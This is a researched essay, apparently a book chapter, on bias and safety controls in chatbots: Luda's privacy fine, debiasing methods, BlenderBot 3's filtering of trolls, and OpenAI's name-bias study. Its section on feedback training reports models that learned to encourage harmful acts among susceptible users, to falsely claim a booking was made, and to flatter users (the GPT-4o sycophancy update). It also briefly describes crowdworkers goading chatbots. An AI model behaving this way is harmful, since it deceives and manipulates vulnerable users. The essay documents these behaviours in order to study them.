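A pilot with 2,000 testers will probably miss a rare failure. If one user in 10,000 would hit on a certain way of drawing out a hostile reply, the chance that at least one tester does so is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18%. Among 820,000 users, about 82 will find it, and any of them can post a screenshot. A longer list would not have stopped "Yuck, I really hate them" either, for the same reason it would not have stopped Tay's answer about the Holocaust.

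### What the regulator punished

On 28 April 2021 the PIPC fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It was the commission's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the total consisted of two penalties, of 55.5 and 47.8 million won. Oh gives the total as 133 million won, apparently by mistake. The fine comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company used.

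The main dispute was about consent. The terms of the two apps mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to them. The commission held that nobody could have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would use their messages. It also found that the company had

- collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent,
- processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent,
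- kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and
- posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them.

All eight violations concerned how Scatter Lab obtained, used, kept or published personal information, not what Luda said about minorities. Oh notes that South Korea has no comprehensive anti-discrimination law. Privacy law still works as a control on training data. If Scatter Lab had asked its customers whether a chatbot could send their love messages to strangers, many would surely have refused, leaving a smaller and less intimate database. But the law does not regulate what the messages express, so a database of hostile remarks would have complied with it if everyone had consented. Even proper consent from the customers would have covered only half of each conversation, because the person on the other end had never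 used the app.

Some users sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered the company to pay damages. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) puts these at 100,000 to 400,000 won per user. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* records that the court rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was scientific research, which needs no consent. Scatter Lab has appealed. A plaintiff awarded 400,000 won would receive more than 2,000 times the regulator's fine per person.

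### The second Luda

Kim said in August 2021 that the company had erased the data and conversations used for the first version and was asking Science of Love's users for consent again. The new Luda would compose its own replies. Kim gave the example of a stored message such as "I'm still doing this", which the chatbot would use only as a hint to write "I'm working hard". Users are much less likely to receive a stranger's actual words this way, but the model can still reproduce prejudice in the messages it was trained on.

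Scatter Lab planned to label its data to counter prejudice. Three people would judge whether a sentence was discriminatory, using a guideline based on government guidance and research on ethics. Kim admitted that the judgement is difficult, since "I don't like that person" may be harmless or discriminatory depending on who that person is and why. Labelling is also slow. If three people each spent five seconds on every message in a database the size of the first Luda's, the task would take more than 400,000 hours of work, or about 200 working years. A company with that much text has to label a sample and use a classifier for the rest.

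Scatter Lab published ethical guidelines in 2022 and that August replaced them with a checklist written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups. Cha reports in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* that Kim presented the final draft on 26 August, while the second Luda was in open beta testing. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* later reported two million users for the company's companion chatbots.

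Scatter Lab kept Luda's persona as a young woman. Oh finds only one vague sentence about sexual harassment in the checklist and objects that the company treated the affair as an engineering problem. Scatter Lab answers that women in their twenties and thirties developed Luda, largely for women and girls. Oh replies that the company's chief executive, co-founders and most of its engineers are men. Parke (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies*, likewise connects the privacy failure to personas designed to simulate intimacy. This criticism seems right about the choice of data, because a company that wants a chatbot to talk like a girlfriend will look for girlfriends' messages. It does less to explain the remarks on Black and disabled people, which a male persona built from the same kind of chats could have made as easily.

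### Deleting hostile examples

Researchers had looked for hate speech in chatbot training data before Luda. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, ran a hate-speech detector over four conversation datasets that developers commonly used for training. It flagged 0.63% of the Twitter dataset, 2.38% of political discussions on Reddit, 0.66% of film dialogue, and 0.01% of technical support chats about the operating system Ubuntu.

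They then trained two dialogue models on the Twitter collection. When the models chose their words partly at random, in proportion to the learned probabilities, the detector marked 0.65% and 0.47% of the replies, close to the rate in the training data. When the models searched for the most probable reply, the rates dropped to 0.01% and 0.06%. The way a model picks its words can therefore hide most of the hostility it has learned. But searching for the most probable reply also makes the replies duller, since the most probable reply to almost anything is something like "I don't know".

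Developers can run the detector over the training data and delete whatever it marks, but detectors make mistakes. This one took "killing a process", a programmers' term for stopping a program, for hate speech, and the researchers had to correct for it. A harder problem is that much prejudice contains nothing offensive. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, had three people check every character description in LIGHT, a collection of dialogues that paid volunteers had written for a fantasy game. The checkers flagged just over 2% of the descriptions, which the researchers removed. They did not flag the farmer's wife who says she is not very attractive but loyal, or the woman who spends her days washing clothes and cleaning. Each description is acceptable by itself, and the bias shows only in how many of the women are described this way.

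Deleting hostile messages also leaves gaps in the training data. If Scatter Lab had removed every hostile message about lesbians and few friendly ones remained, Luda would have had little material for responding to a lesbian user about her own life.

### Swapping gendered words

Word swapping, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation, changes the proportions without deleting anything. A program copies each dialogue that contains a gendered word and, in the copy, replaces the word with its counterpart from a list, so "she" becomes "he" and "grandmother" becomes "grandfather". If a collection has 900 dialogues in which a mechanic is "he" and 100 in which a mechanic is "she", adding a swapped copy of each gives 1,000 of both.

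The method works well on "My sister fixes engines and she loves it", which becomes "My brother fixes engines and he loves it". But it also turns "My sister is pregnant and she is scared of the birth" into "My brother is pregnant and he is scared of the birth". Some trans men do give birth, but copies like this teach the model that brothers are pregnant as often as sisters. With enough such pairs, the model also learns to reply the same way whether the user writes "sister" or "brother". That is the aim for questions about engines, but it is a problem when a user asks which cancer screening a sister or a brother should have, because the answers should differ.

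Swapping words from a simple list of pairs also causes grammatical errors, because "her" should become "his" in "her job" but "him" in "I told her". The lists can be incomplete, and Dinan and colleagues found that theirs lacked "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT. Swapping doesn't reduce hostility directed at everyone, because an insult is still insulting after its gendered words are changed.

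Editing the model's word vectors instead of its training text did little to reduce gender bias. Henderson and colleagues trained a language model on vectors from which other researchers had subtracted the gender direction, and had it continue sentences about 50 stereotypically male and 50 stereotypically female occupations. After the male occupations, 74.4% of the gendered words were male, compared with 75.5% with the original vectors.

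### Collecting balanced data and labelling it

Dinan and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, combined word swapping with two other controls. They chose LIGHT because it was the most skewed toward men of six dialogue collections they measured. Of its gendered words, 73.4% were male, and it had 1.6 times as many male characters as female ones.

For the new data, people rewrote existing characters by hand as the opposite gender, using a king's description to write a queen's, for example, and created other characters from scratch. The researchers asked for strong and diverse descriptions and warned against stereotypes, but the writers still produced three times as many men as women. The researchers had to leave those male characters out to balance the set. In all, 2,629 characters were added. Writers then used the balanced set to write 507 new dialogues, about 6% of the size of the original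 collection, and were told to assume that the sexes were equal in the characters' world.

The remaining method of control is to label the training examples. Before training, a program sorts every reply into one of four groups by the gendered words it contains: none, only male, only female, or both. It attaches a marker for the group to the input, and the model learns which kind of reply goes with which marker. When the model is in use, the operator chooses the marker. If the operator chooses the marker for no gendered words, the model avoids such words.

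The untreated model's replies were more biased than its training data. When the human-written reply contained only female gendered words, nearly 78% of the gendered words in the model's reply were male. In one exchange it wrote "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." The model with all three controls wrote "i am the queen's daughter!" Each control helped somewhat, and combining them worked best. A classifier marked 14.25% of the untreated model's replies as offensive, compared with 13.0% of the human replies and 10.37% of the combined model's. In a comparison of 100 conversations, people found the combined model's gender harder to guess and rated the model just as engaging.

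These results somewhat overstate how well the labels would work in practice. In the main test, each labelled model received the correct marker for every reply, which indicated whether the human had used male or female words. The untreated model did not get this information. The correct marker would not be available for a chatbot in service, so its operator would have to settle on one marker or find a way of choosing. The researchers used the neutral marker in the human comparison, but it has a drawback. If it works as intended, a woman who writes about her wife will get a reply that contains neither "wife" nor "she".

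Labels are still the most adaptable of these controls. Dinan and colleagues point out that a classifier for sexism could assign them instead of a word list. By the same reasoning, Scatter Lab could have turned its reviewers' judgments into labels and had Luda generate responses using only the "not discriminatory" label, without discarding the rest of the data.

### Training against an adversary

In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a three-step method to try to remove prejudice while keeping the differences they considered reasonable, such as "actress" for a woman.

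1. They collect sentences that mention one gender and contain no offensive language, strong emotion, or words about careers and family. They treat the gendered content of these sentences as acceptable.
2. On these sentences they train a program that turns a sentence into two lists of numbers. The first should contain everything needed to tell whether the sentence is about a man or a woman, and the second should contain everything else.
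3. They then train the dialogue model against an opponent, a classifier that sees only the second list for each reply and tries to guess the gender. If it succeeds, the reply must differ by gender in some way beyond the acceptable one, and the training adjusts the dialogue model to make guessing harder.

For the test, they wrote 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in their gendered words, one about a man and one about a woman, and counted how many replies a classifier labeled offensive. They trained separate models on conversations from Twitter and from Reddit's film forum. The table also includes a method that moves the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she" closer together during training.

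| Offensive replies to messages about men / women | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 17.5% / 22.3% | 21.3% / 27.3% |
| Word swapping | 30.8% / 32.1% | 38.3% / 52.9% |
| Pulling word vectors together | 24.1% / 24.1% | 48.1% / 48.1% |
| Adversarial training | 12.8% / 13.3% | 17.4% / 17.8% |

Word swapping narrowed the gap on Twitter but more than doubled it on Reddit, and it made replies more offensive for both sexes on both sites. The vector method almost eliminated the gap by giving nearly identical replies to both messages. It would be the best of the four if judged by the gap alone, but almost half of its Reddit replies were offensive. Adversarial training did well on both the gap and offensiveness, and its replies were more varied than the untreated model's.

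Other measurements in the same paper are less encouraging. On Twitter, the share of positive replies fell from 12.2% to 3.3% for messages about men and from 4.6% to 2.9% for messages about women, so the gap narrowed mainly because positive replies became rarer for both. Career words had appeared about seven times as often in replies about men. After training, the rates were nearly equal, at 6 per 10,000 replies about men and 4 about women, but such low rates do not help users who want to talk about work. The separation in step 2 was also incomplete. On Twitter, a simple classifier could still guess the gender from the second list 68% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

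The definition of acceptable content also allowed a stereotype. When a message was about a sick boy, the model replied that he was a very handsome man. When the same message was about a girl, it replied that she was a beautiful woman. Liu and colleagues present this as a success because the replies differ by gender without being negative. Someone worried about a sick child would probably disagree. The filter excluded career and family words but not remarks on looks, so the model learned to treat those remarks as acceptable.

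The models in both experiments were tiny by present standards, and neither went through the post-training that shapes a current chatbot's answers, so the percentages predict little about ChatGPT or its rivals. One of the drawbacks, the loss of differences that matter, also appears in the much larger models that Wang and colleagues tested, though nobody has traced it to swapped or rebalanced data.

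The experiments also provide little evidence about first-person fairness. Liu and colleagues distinguish the gender of the person a message is about from the gender of the person talking to the chatbot, and they studied only the first. Dinan and colleagues counted gendered words in replies. A chatbot could pass both tests and still give its female users poorer answers than its male users.

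## BlenderBot 3: learning from users while filtering out hostile ones

On 5 August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website and asked visitors to help improve it. Any adult in the United States could use it after agreeing that Meta might release the conversations for research. Meta's researchers had trained earlier chatbots first on a large amount of text from Reddit, and then on a smaller set of conversations written by paid workers, whose topics may not be the ones the public wants to talk about. The researchers knew that opening a chatbot to the public had ruined Tay, which *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites as an example of hostile users. Their plan put several checks between what a user typed and what the chatbot learned.

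### From a user's rating to a retrained model

Each reply had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A user who pressed thumbs-down could give a reason, for example that the reply was off topic, incorrect or rude. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

A safety classifier, backed by a keyword list, checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for a few topics, such as self-harm and covid.

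Tay learned during use, but Meta stored BlenderBot 3's conversations and retrained the model later in large batches. The delay gave staff time to filter the data and test the new version. If a hundred people spent a night abusing the chatbot, their messages could fill the log, but the next visitor would still talk to the same model.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report what happened when Meta carried out the plan. They worked with 227,637 conversations from the first fifteen weeks, in which users had left 94,428 ratings. The new version, BlenderBot 3x, came out of four steps:

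1. They trained a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. It learned from the users' ratings, from 22,928 judgements by paid reviewers, and from older collections of safe and unsafe messages.
2. The reward model and an updated safety classifier labelled the replies in the log, most of which no user had rated.
3. The researchers dropped replies labelled good if the user in the conversation had written unsafe messages.
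4. They retrained the chatbot to make good replies more probable and bad ones less probable. They did this three times.

Paid reviewers rated 85.3% of the old model's replies as good, compared with 94.4% of the new model's. The share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The sample included only conversations that had been harmless before the rated reply, so these results are weak evidence of how the new model handled hostile users.

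Xu and colleagues also tried removing the ratings of users who often disagreed with the reward model's predictions. A reward model trained on users' ratings alone matched the reviewers' verdicts 80.7% of the time, and removing the suspicious users' ratings raised this only slightly, to 82.0%. Training on the paid judgements alone gave 88.8%, although there were only a quarter as many of them.

### Telling helpers from trolls

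The method for spotting suspicious users came from a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which calls sincere users "helpers" and careless or malicious ones "trolls". Nobody can be sure which users of a public website are trolls, so the researchers built a benchmark, SafetyMix, from messages whose correct labels they knew.

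For each run, the researchers divided 200 messages among simulated users, about ten to each. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly as safe or unsafe. The other half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and measured its error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

The researchers scored individual messages by splitting the data into parts, training a model on all but one part, and comparing its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They removed messages where the prediction and label disagreed. They scored users by counting how often each one disagreed with the model, and removed all messages from users above a threshold. A combined method removed all messages from the worst users, then the suspicious messages from the rest.

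They also tried a softer method, which gives each message a trust score:

score = α × (agreement on this message) + (1 − α) × (average agreement on the user's other messages)

Agreement here is the probability the model assigns to the label the user chose. The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the message counts relative to the user's record. The method removes messages with low scores.

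| Classifier's error rate | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removing single messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removing whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined method | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Removing exactly the trolls' bad data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method cut the error rate from 31% to 12% against ordinary trolls. Removing whole users worked less well, partly because it also discarded messages that trolls had labelled correctly. The combined method was wasteful too, since only 54% of the messages it removed were troll examples.

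"Gaslight trolls" write only unsafe messages, avoid obvious bad language, and label everything as safe. When half the users were gaslight trolls, every filter in the table made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suspect that the filters fail because the data contain no correctly labelled examples of such messages. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against discrimination, because people often express prejudice in ordinary words.

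They then tested the soft score on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3, and it again did better than scoring each message separately. However, they had decided which messages were "troll-like" by asking paid reviewers whether each one was a good response. A person can give a poor response without being hostile, for instance by misunderstanding a question in their second language.

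### How an honest user can be scored as a troll

All these methods treat disagreement with the model as a sign of bad faith. Suppose a Muslim user, Fatima, rates ten of a chatbot's replies. She rates six as most people would, and the model gives each of those ratings a probability of 0.9. In the other four, the chatbot politely belittles Muslims, for example by expressing surprise that her family let her study engineering. Fatima marks these four as rude, but most users let similar remarks pass, so the model gives each of those ratings a probability of only 0.1.

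If the operator removes every user who disagrees with the model more than 30% of the time, it removes Fatima, who disagrees 40% of the time. It then discards all ten of her ratings, including the six that nobody disputes.

The soft score is gentler but still removes Fatima's complaints. With α at 0.5, each complaint's own agreement of 0.1 adds 0.5 × 0.1 to its score. Her other nine ratings have an average agreement of (6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/9, or 0.63, which brings the total to about 0.37. If the cut-off is 0.45, all four complaints are removed. They score this low because the chatbot insulted her four times in ten replies. If a user received only one such remark in ten replies, the complaint would score 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.50, and would stay.

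A troll who marked four harmless replies as rude would get the same scores as Fatima. The filter would remove both, and the chatbot would then be retrained on ratings in which hardly anyone objects to polite contempt for Muslims.

This is most likely to affect people who regularly notice insults that the majority misses, such as members of religious and ethnic minorities, or disabled people who object to being pitied. The rule in step 3 above could affect others, such as a gay man who quotes a slur someone shouted at him. His message may trip the safety classifier, and the chatbot then cannot learn from the sympathetic reply he received.

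Nobody has measured how often this happens, but Meta's data suggest that honest disagreement is common. Users marked 2,272 of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate. When Xu and colleagues showed each of these replies to three paid reviewers, the majority rated 45.8% of them good. Trolls and accidental taps must account for some of the difference. But the figure was still 44.0% in conversations where the safety classifier had flagged few or no messages, so hostile users cannot explain all of it.

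The reward model's accuracy figures do not settle the matter either, because the test included only replies on which all three reviewers agreed. It would therefore have excluded most complaints like Fatima's, on which people disagree. An operator could reduce the risk cheaply by having people from different groups read a sample of the deleted ratings before retraining.

### A classifier around the model or safety trained into it

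The safety classifier in BlenderBot 3 drew on an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), in which researchers paid people to goad chatbots into saying something offensive. The workers often began by swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily, so the researchers told them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead. As a result, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the chatbots wrote more. The researchers used the 5,784 conversations they collected to train a better classifier.

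The study compared two ways of using a classifier. The classifier can stay outside the model and check messages during each conversation, as in BlenderBot 3. Or developers can use it once, before training, to find offensive exchanges in the data and replace the replies with a change of subject, such as "How about we talk about Piccadilly Circus?" The model then learns to change the subject. The researchers call this "baked-in" safety, and its advantage is that people who download the model cannot simply switch the protection off.

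The researchers tested two ways of making a chatbot safer on 180 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke one. Reviewers found 55.0% of the unprotected model's replies acceptable. Building safety into the model raised this to 75.6%, while placing the same classifier around the model raised it to 87.2%. The best model with built-in safety reached 78.3%, and a classifier trained on conversations of this kind reached 94.4%. Reviewers found the chatbot about as engaging with that classifier as without it, and in friendly conversations it changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies.

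Another classifier steered the chatbot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual content. Adding it brought acceptable replies to 96.6%, but it also raised the rate of subject changes in friendly conversation from 0.3% to 4.8%, repeating the mistake Microsoft made with Zo.

The researchers also tried cleaning the Reddit text used in the first stage of training. Removing everything by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged as unsafe cut the text by 70%. Removing only the flagged exchanges cut it by 30% and produced a safer model. The classifier flagged 5.8% of that model's replies, against 11.1% for the model trained without the flagged authors. This seems to contradict Ju and colleagues' finding that judging users by their whole record helps. But the simulated trolls in their study gave mostly wrong labels, whereas much of the offensive text on Reddit comes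 from people who are usually inoffensive.

Meta's researchers returned to baked-in safety in the 2023 study, using a smaller version of BlenderBot 3. When they trained it to answer unsafe messages with one stock sentence, it used the sentence in harmless conversations too, and the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. They fixed this by varying the sentence and adding examples of harmless conversations in which the model should not use it. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, and a classifier rated 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations safe. The safety figure is probably too high, since the same classifier had also helped choose the training examples.

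Every figure in this comparison depends on what the reviewers considered offensive. The 2020 study relied on agreement among English-speaking reviewers in the United States, and the researchers concede that this may miss offence to minority groups. The troll filter has the same fault, so a chatbot with both controls could fail to recognise that a reply offends Fatima and then disregard her feedback about it.

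### What BlenderBot 3 still got wrong in public

Within days of the launch, Bloomberg reported that BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Meta's reviewers later judged 0.59% of its replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. A conversation counted as adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. The chatbot gave about twelve replies in an average conversation, so if the inappropriate replies were spread evenly, about 7% of standard conversations and about a quarter of adversarial ones contained at least one.

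Reviewers found 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's. The researchers noticed far less hostility during a small advertising trial before the launch than after the press coverage, when many visitors wanted to argue about politics or Meta's chief executive. The number of trolls to filter out therefore depends partly on how a company presents its chatbot.

The outer classifier was necessary. When Shuster and colleagues gave the model hateful messages without it, an automatic check marked 42.6% of the replies as offensive, compared with 6.5% for the first BlenderBot. In the same report, they inserted different identity terms into otherwise identical sentences and measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence. The results differed significantly for 76% of pairs of religious terms and 60% of pairs of nationalities. These differences show that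 the model treats the terms differently, but not that a Muslim user would get a worse reply than a Christian one.

### When sincere users reward harmful answers

Filtering out trolls does not guarantee that the remaining ratings are safe to learn from. People can sincerely like an answer that is bad for them, and some people are more prone to this than others.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model is trained to please such people. The researchers took a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already behaved safely and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rated sensible advice highly. A minority, whose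 background notes suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to encouragement to do the harmful thing.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. This also happened when the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

If 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, a model that gives everyone sensible advice pleases 980 users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 20. A model that can tell the groups apart pleases all 1,000, so training on ratings favours it. Average satisfaction goes up, but all the harm falls on the 20 susceptible users. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also failed to detect the harm, since the model trained with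 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another model veto harmful conversations before training, which often helped, but not reliably. In a setting where a booking tool failed, the model trained without the veto learned to tell users that it had booked their trip. With the veto, it stopped lying about the booking but learned to persuade users not to take the trip.

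A filter like Ju and colleagues' might protect the susceptible users, though neither study tested this. If the model that checks the ratings has no information about the user, it will treat praise for harmful advice as trolling, and the filter will remove it. Ignoring a minority's ratings would then benefit that minority. But if the checking model has information about the user's background, it may learn that such users usually praise such advice, and then it won't flag the praise.

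These users were simulated, and the largest model tested was small by today's standards. The nearest real case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI released the update after people in a trial liked it, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

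The episode confirms that learning from user approval can make a widely used chatbot worse. OpenAI described a change that affected users generally, so the episode leaves open whether real chatbots single out susceptible people.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that question in *When Chatbots Accommodate*. They analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. They grouped users by their answers to questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness, and by their attachment to the chatbot. GPT-4.1 asked users at high psychological risk fewer follow-up questions, and Replika gave more advice to strongly attached users.

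Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, with good reason. The Replika data consist of 47 conversations, a few of them extremely long. On both companion services, the subject of the conversation affected the chatbot's responses more than the user's age or gender did, so a gap between two groups of users may reflect only what they talked about. It is also unclear whether asking fewer questions harmed anyone. The more solid finding is that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions over four weeks of use.

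### Is exploiting vulnerable users discrimination?

Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that companion chatbots may discriminate against vulnerable users. These chatbots depend on engagement, so their most valuable users are those who easily become attached, such as children, the bereaved, the isolated and people with mental illnesses. The chatbots keep these users talking and harm them more than others, without excluding them or expressing hostility to them. Uğuz compares this to indirect discrimination, but concedes that the label is open to debate.

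One objection is that vulnerability is not a protected characteristic. The law on indirect discrimination covers an unequal effect only when the people at a disadvantage share a trait that the law protects, and loneliness and grief are not usually among those traits. If being easy to exploit were enough, every misleading advertisement would discriminate against the people who believed it. Loneliness and grief also come and go, so it would be hard to say who belonged to the group.

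This objection is convincing for a lonely or grieving adult, but Uğuz's list also includes children and people with mental illnesses or cognitive impairments. Many laws prohibit age and disability discrimination, at least in some settings. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them disabled, and it draws 20 users into harmful dependence, 12 of them disabled. The rate is 12% for disabled users and 0.9% for everyone else. If the law covers the service and the operator can't justify the practice, this is ordinary indirect discrimination and doesn't require a new category.

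The other eight users need a different kind of protection. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it treats this as a wrong separate from discrimination. But the ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it is unclear whether a recent bereavement would count.

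## ChatGPT and users' names: measuring bias and reducing it in training

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 came partly from ratings that rewarded flattery. Developers also use post-training to steer models away from stereotypes. In OpenAI's study of users' names, Eloundou and colleagues, who supplied the "ECE" example, tried to measure how well this works. They replayed more than a million real ChatGPT requests under different first names. They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model receives scores for its answers and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones.

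### How a name reaches the model

In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. This often came from memory, where the most common entry was a sentence stating the user's name. Memory can also hold clues to a user's wealth. Users could write a profile of themselves, called custom instructions, which the software gave the model in every conversation.

In the system prompt, OpenAI told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request was directly related to it. The researchers tested names supplied through the profile and through memory. The tasks with the most stereotyping were largely the same, but the rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory. The instruction about the profile may explain some of this gap, though the two features differ in other ways too.

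### Replaying real requests

The requests came from paying ChatGPT subscribers who wrote in English between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. OpenAI included only chats it had permission to use, and removed personal information from them. To sort the requests, the researchers had GPT-4o label a sample of 10,000, then settled on nine domains, such as employment, health and travel, and 66 tasks within them, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. About 30% of a further 11.4 million requests fitted one of these tasks. The researchers kept up to 20,000 requests for each task, plus 100,000 chosen at random from all requests.

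ChatGPT answered each request four times, twice as if the user had a randomly chosen woman's name and twice as if the user had a man's name. Matching each answer for a woman's name with each answer for a man's name gave four pairs to compare. The main gender test used 30 names, and another 320 names allowed comparisons by race as well.

GPT-4o then judged the pairs, so that staff did not have to read private chats. The researchers designed and debugged the procedure on public collections of chats. They took only totals and descriptions of differences from the private chats. The model had to keep each description to six words, partly to avoid revealing anything about a particular user.

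In an early version, the researchers labeled which answer had gone to the woman and which to the man. The judge classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the labels. Such a judge might flag a pair of answers that suggested nursing to Mary and medicine to John, and also flag the pair if the suggestions were reversed.

The researchers fixed this by hiding the labels. The judge had to decide whether giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because a model's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. The researchers also filtered out text that stated a name or implied the user's gender or race. This stopped the judge from guessing the labels, but it could have removed some of the most blatant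 cases, such as an answer that brought up the user's sex for no reason.

### The net stereotype rate

The forward rate is the share of pairs in which the woman received the stereotypically female answer and the man the stereotypically male one. The reverse rate is the share in which those answers were swapped. The net stereotype rate is the forward rate minus the reverse rate.

In the ECE request, the stereotype is classroom projects for a woman and engineering projects for a man. If both groups get each kind half the time, the forward and reverse rates are both 25%, so the net rate is zero. If women instead get classroom projects 60% of the time and men get them 40% of the time, the forward rate is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, the reverse rate is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

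With two kinds of answer, the net rate is always the difference between the groups' shares. If women get classroom projects with probability *a* and men with probability *b*, then

net rate = a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

In the example, this is 60% minus 40%.

The published figures average this rate over many requests, so a figure can be low even if a few requests produce strong stereotyping. If 5 requests in 1,000 have a net rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is 0.1%. A request counts as negative if the model goes against the stereotype, for instance by recommending nursing to Steve more often than to Nancy. Negative requests could offset the others in the average, but the researchers rarely found any.

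### What the researchers found

On random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested. A million pairs of answers would contain fewer than 1,000 stereotypes beyond those expected by chance. Any one person would rarely see one, but hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT.

The rates varied widely by task and were highest in open-ended writing. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, exceeded 2% for story writing, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Chance explains little of these rates, since reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones across the tasks.

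In stories, the main character's gender tended to match the gender suggested by the user's name. This may not hurt anyone, since a girl who asks for a bedtime story may be pleased to get a heroine. It would be worse if the heroines stayed at home while the heroes explored. The judge had to classify the difference in each pair as harmful or not, so the harm rate depends on the standard it applied.

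Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the quality of answers from GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and tone. They found no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

A separate search for patterns did find small differences. GPT-4o looked at seven requests at a time, with both answers to each, and suggested how the two sets of answers differed. It then merged similar suggestions and checked each one against the full sample, and the researchers kept those that passed a strict statistical test. Across 100,000 requests, GPT-4o chose the answer given to the woman as the one in simpler language 52.1% of the time, counting ties as half. It chose the answer given to the man slightly more often as the one with more specific examples (51.3%) and as the one with more error handling or advanced checks (50.9%).

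The last two differences seem to be differences in quality. If they are real, a woman who asks for a program is slightly more likely to get one that crashes on bad input. The differences are too small for a user to notice, and people often disagreed with GPT-4o about this sort of feature, so the researchers call these results a proof of concept. But the results are still a reason not to treat "no significant difference in quality" as proof that the answers were equally good.

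### Before and after reinforcement learning

When a user called Melissa asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini answered that it was a ratio of adults to infants. It told a user called Anthony that the ratio concerned chromosomes and was used in genetic algorithms. After reinforcement learning, the model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

The researchers compared early and finished versions of four models on 18 tasks that had shown bias and on a random sample of chats. Harmful gender stereotypes were rarer in the finished versions in every task, at roughly one-twelfth to one-third of the early versions' rates.

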